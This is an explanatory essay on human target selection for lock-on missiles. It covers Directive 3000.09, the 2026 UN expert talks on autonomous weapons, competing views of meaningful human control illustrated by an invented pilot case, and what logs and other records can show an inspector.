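These definitions don't depend on how much the operator knows. The pilot who locked a Maverick onto a ground fire in February 1998 had selected that patch of the picture, so the missile still counted as semi-autonomous. Any duty to find out what the warm patch is comes from Directive 3000.09's separate requirements that operators take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

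### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes its working definition, which covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

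The hardest question for weapons with a lock was what counts as human selection. A weapon stays out of the autonomous category if a person chooses a specific target, but not if the person only describes a kind of target in advance. The experts disagreed about groups of targets. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that Bangladesh wanted the exception to cover only "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each one. Panama and Colombia also preferred this wording, while Spain supported the chair's proposal, "specific group of targets".

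The chair's wording was still in the text on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that the wording meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A pilot could therefore select a column of vehicles without judging each one. This is reasonable for tanks in open desert but would be dangerous for a column like the refugee convoy near Djakovica.

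Ireland raised another problem with the exception. It said an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels, and it supported a Brazilian proposal to take time and place into account. A Maverick's flight is short enough for most assessments to remain correct. If a weapon searches for an hour after a person chooses its target, the situation is much more likely to have changed.

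The experts settled less about human judgement itself, though they had already agreed in 2019 that it was essential for complying with the law. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the July draft of the report for requiring human judgement and control and for listing four measures to put this into practice, and urged governments to keep that level of detail. But Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls the adopted report "heavily watered-down". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report doesn't fully reflect the progress in the talks but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

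Just before the report's adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the report's references to human judgement and control created no legal standard beyond existing law, and shouldn't be read as requiring constant, direct human control during every phase of a weapon's use. This is one government's interpretation, but it shows that countries could accept the same wording without agreeing on how much it required.

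The treaty's review conference in November didn't resolve this. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, and any country could block a decision.

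Løvold describes how the wording became weaker during the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., countries would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, they would only "elaborate" one, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The conference therefore set no standard for how much an operator must know. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not set one for a pilot who locks onto a specific target, because it might not cover that kind of attack.

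### Three views of one lock

People who agree that a human should select the target can still disagree about what else is needed. In an invented case, a briefing tells a pilot that four enemy tanks are at the edge of a wood. Forty minutes later, the pilot looks there from 2.7 km away through the imaginary 250-line seeker and sees one warm shape. In the 1.5-degree view, a tank at that range would have about four cycles across it. The usual formula gives a 74 percent chance of recognising it as a tank and a 22 percent chance of identifying the model.

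The pilot decides that the shape is one of the four tanks, locks on and launches. The missile will arrive in about 11 seconds. The shape could instead be a logging machine with a warm engine, or an allied tank that reached the wood after the briefing.

**Selection and responsibility.** One view is that the pilot need only choose the target and accept responsibility for the result. This view is more often assumed in definitions than argued for explicitly. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to it when it classifies a weapon by whether the operator selects the target, but the directive as a whole requires more.

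The view has some practical advantages. Investigators can easily check whether someone gave the order, and a pilot who expects to answer for mistakes has a reason to look carefully. But accepting responsibility doesn't give the pilot any information about the target. Under this view, a lock is equally acceptable whether the shape is a tank or a logging machine, and even a lock made with a blank screen would be acceptable if the pilot took the blame afterwards.

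In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots argues that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. This argument is strong when commanders give an operator a poor picture, an outdated briefing and no way to check either, because blaming the operator alone would not fix what caused the mistake.

A second view is that a person controls a weapon only if they know enough to judge the attack. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave an influential version in a 2015 primer on "meaningful human control". They said operators should make conscious decisions, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. They also called for properly tested weapons and trained operators.

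The pilot in the example knows that the missile will follow a warm patch and that nobody can call it back, and has fair evidence that the target is a tank. The pilot's knowledge of the context is weakest, because the briefing is 40 minutes old and the pilot hasn't asked whether anyone else has entered the wood. If a controller could rule out allied tanks and forestry work, the pilot might know enough even with the same picture. If the controller didn't know, the pilot could fly closer for another look, or leave.

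The ICRC similarly says that the law requires people to make judgements specific to the context. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argues that distinguishing civilians from combatants depends on situational awareness, because soldiers always have to interpret military rules in a particular situation. In the example, knowing that tanks are lawful targets is of little use if the pilot can't tell what else might be in the wood.

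The British group Article 36, which helped popularise the phrase "meaningful human control", has also stressed that users need information about the target area. But its *Targeting people* (2019) is mainly about weapons that apply force at a time and place their users haven't specified. The pilot in the example has specified both, so the paper's main concern doesn't apply to this kind of lock.

The main objection to this view is that "enough" is hard to define. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call meaningful human control a placeholder and try to give it more precise content. In the UN talks, governments repeatedly complained that similar wording was vague. Sari thinks leaving the term open would be better than adopting a poor definition, which could mislead governments when they write their own rules.

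A fixed threshold for the picture would be a poor way to define how much a person must know. If pilots had to identify the exact model 90 percent of the time, they couldn't attack obvious tank columns from a safe distance. An operator with a clear picture of a civilian car could still meet the standard. Artillery crews often can't see their targets at all, but they can attack lawfully if an observer has good information. A rule about how people fill particular gaps in their knowledge, such as requiring an update when the briefing is older than a set limit, would be easier to apply.

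A third view, which Sari sets out clearly, is that the operator's decision is only one part of a longer process. In NATO's planned attacks, political leaders first decide what kinds of target are acceptable. Intelligence staff then find possible targets, study them and check the evidence. Others decide whether each target is lawful and how important it is, before the crew confirms that it has found the right one. When a target appears suddenly, the same process has to fit into much less time.

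This fits the example well, because the pilot probably wouldn't have looked at the wood without the briefing. It also draws attention to mistakes the pilot couldn't have seen. If a headquarters knew allied tanks were moving into the wood and didn't tell the pilot, an investigation of the lock alone would miss the main cause. In Gaza, the plan for the aid convoy's movements never reached the people who attacked it.

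But the chain can't do the pilot's last task, which is to compare the briefing with the video picture. The briefing described four tanks, and the pilot saw one shape. Trees could have hidden the other three, or all four could have left and the shape could have been something else.

The chain is the best place to look for information that the seeker can't show, but that information helps only if it reaches the person who locks the missile onto the target. The standard of enough information is therefore the better test of the lock itself, though it's less precise. In the example, the attack would meet that standard if a controller had just confirmed that only enemy tanks were in the wood, but not if the pilot could have asked and didn't.

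### What a record of the lock can prove

Suppose an outside inspector receives a computer log showing that the missile got a lock command at 14:32:07 and left the aircraft four seconds later. The log may also give the aircraft's position and the seeker's direction. The log is good evidence that the lock came before the launch, but it doesn't show what the operator saw, what the briefing said or why the operator chose that patch.

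It may not even show that a person chose the target. A drone that can lock on either automatically or at its pilot's command might record the same event in both cases. The definition adopted in September makes this harder because, as the chair of the UN talks explained, it depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. The inspector would need to know what the software could do, which mode it was in and where the command came from.

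The table shows how other records could help.

| Record | What an inspector could learn | What could remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Video as it appeared on the operator's screen | How much detail was visible, and for how long | What the operator noticed |
| Changes of view, contrast and brightness | Whether the operator tried to look more closely | Whether the closer look changed the decision |
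| Briefings and updates, with times | What the operator had reason to expect | Whether the information was true |
| Radio and text messages | What others knew, and whether they passed it on | Whether the operator heard and understood it |
| Software version, mode and source of the command | Whether a person or the software made the selection | How much the person knew |
| Video and tracking data after the lock | Whether the seeker kept following the same object | Whether the object was a lawful target |

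The video has to come from the operator's screen, because the camera's original recording may be much better than what the operator saw. In the 1998 exercise, only the engineers on the ground had a picture. The inspector also has to watch the video at the same speed and size as the operator did. A recording slowed down on a large monitor could make a mistake look careless even though the operator had only two seconds to avoid it.

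From one frame, the inspector could count the lines across the target and estimate what share of people would recognise it. For the shape beside the wood, the estimate is about three in four. That helps the inspector judge whether the picture could have supported the pilot's claim, but it doesn't show whether this pilot recognised a tank or assumed that the shape was one.

A short spoken statement before launch would be better evidence than what the pilot remembers after learning the result. The pilot might say, "One tank, turret visible, controller confirms no friendlies," and investigators could compare this with the video and the controller's messages. The statement would take a few seconds, which a pilot under fire might not have, and crews could start reciting the same words every time. Even so, a statement that contradicted the video would reveal a problem.

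A pilot can hit the right targets without good judgement. If nine out of ten warm shapes in an area are enemy vehicles, a pilot who locks onto shapes at random will be right 90 percent of the time. An inspector would also need records of the shapes the pilot examined and rejected. If someone later identified the rejected objects, these records could show whether the pilot was distinguishing enemy vehicles from other objects.

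The UN talks came close to dealing with records. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July draft required the operation of autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. But the definition of an autonomous weapon could exclude attacks on a target that a person had specifically selected, so the requirement might not apply when a pilot locks onto a target. Türkiye said that the final report shouldn't oblige anyone to share source code or other proprietary technology. An army could therefore give an inspector the video and messages but withhold the software needed to check whether a person had selected the target.
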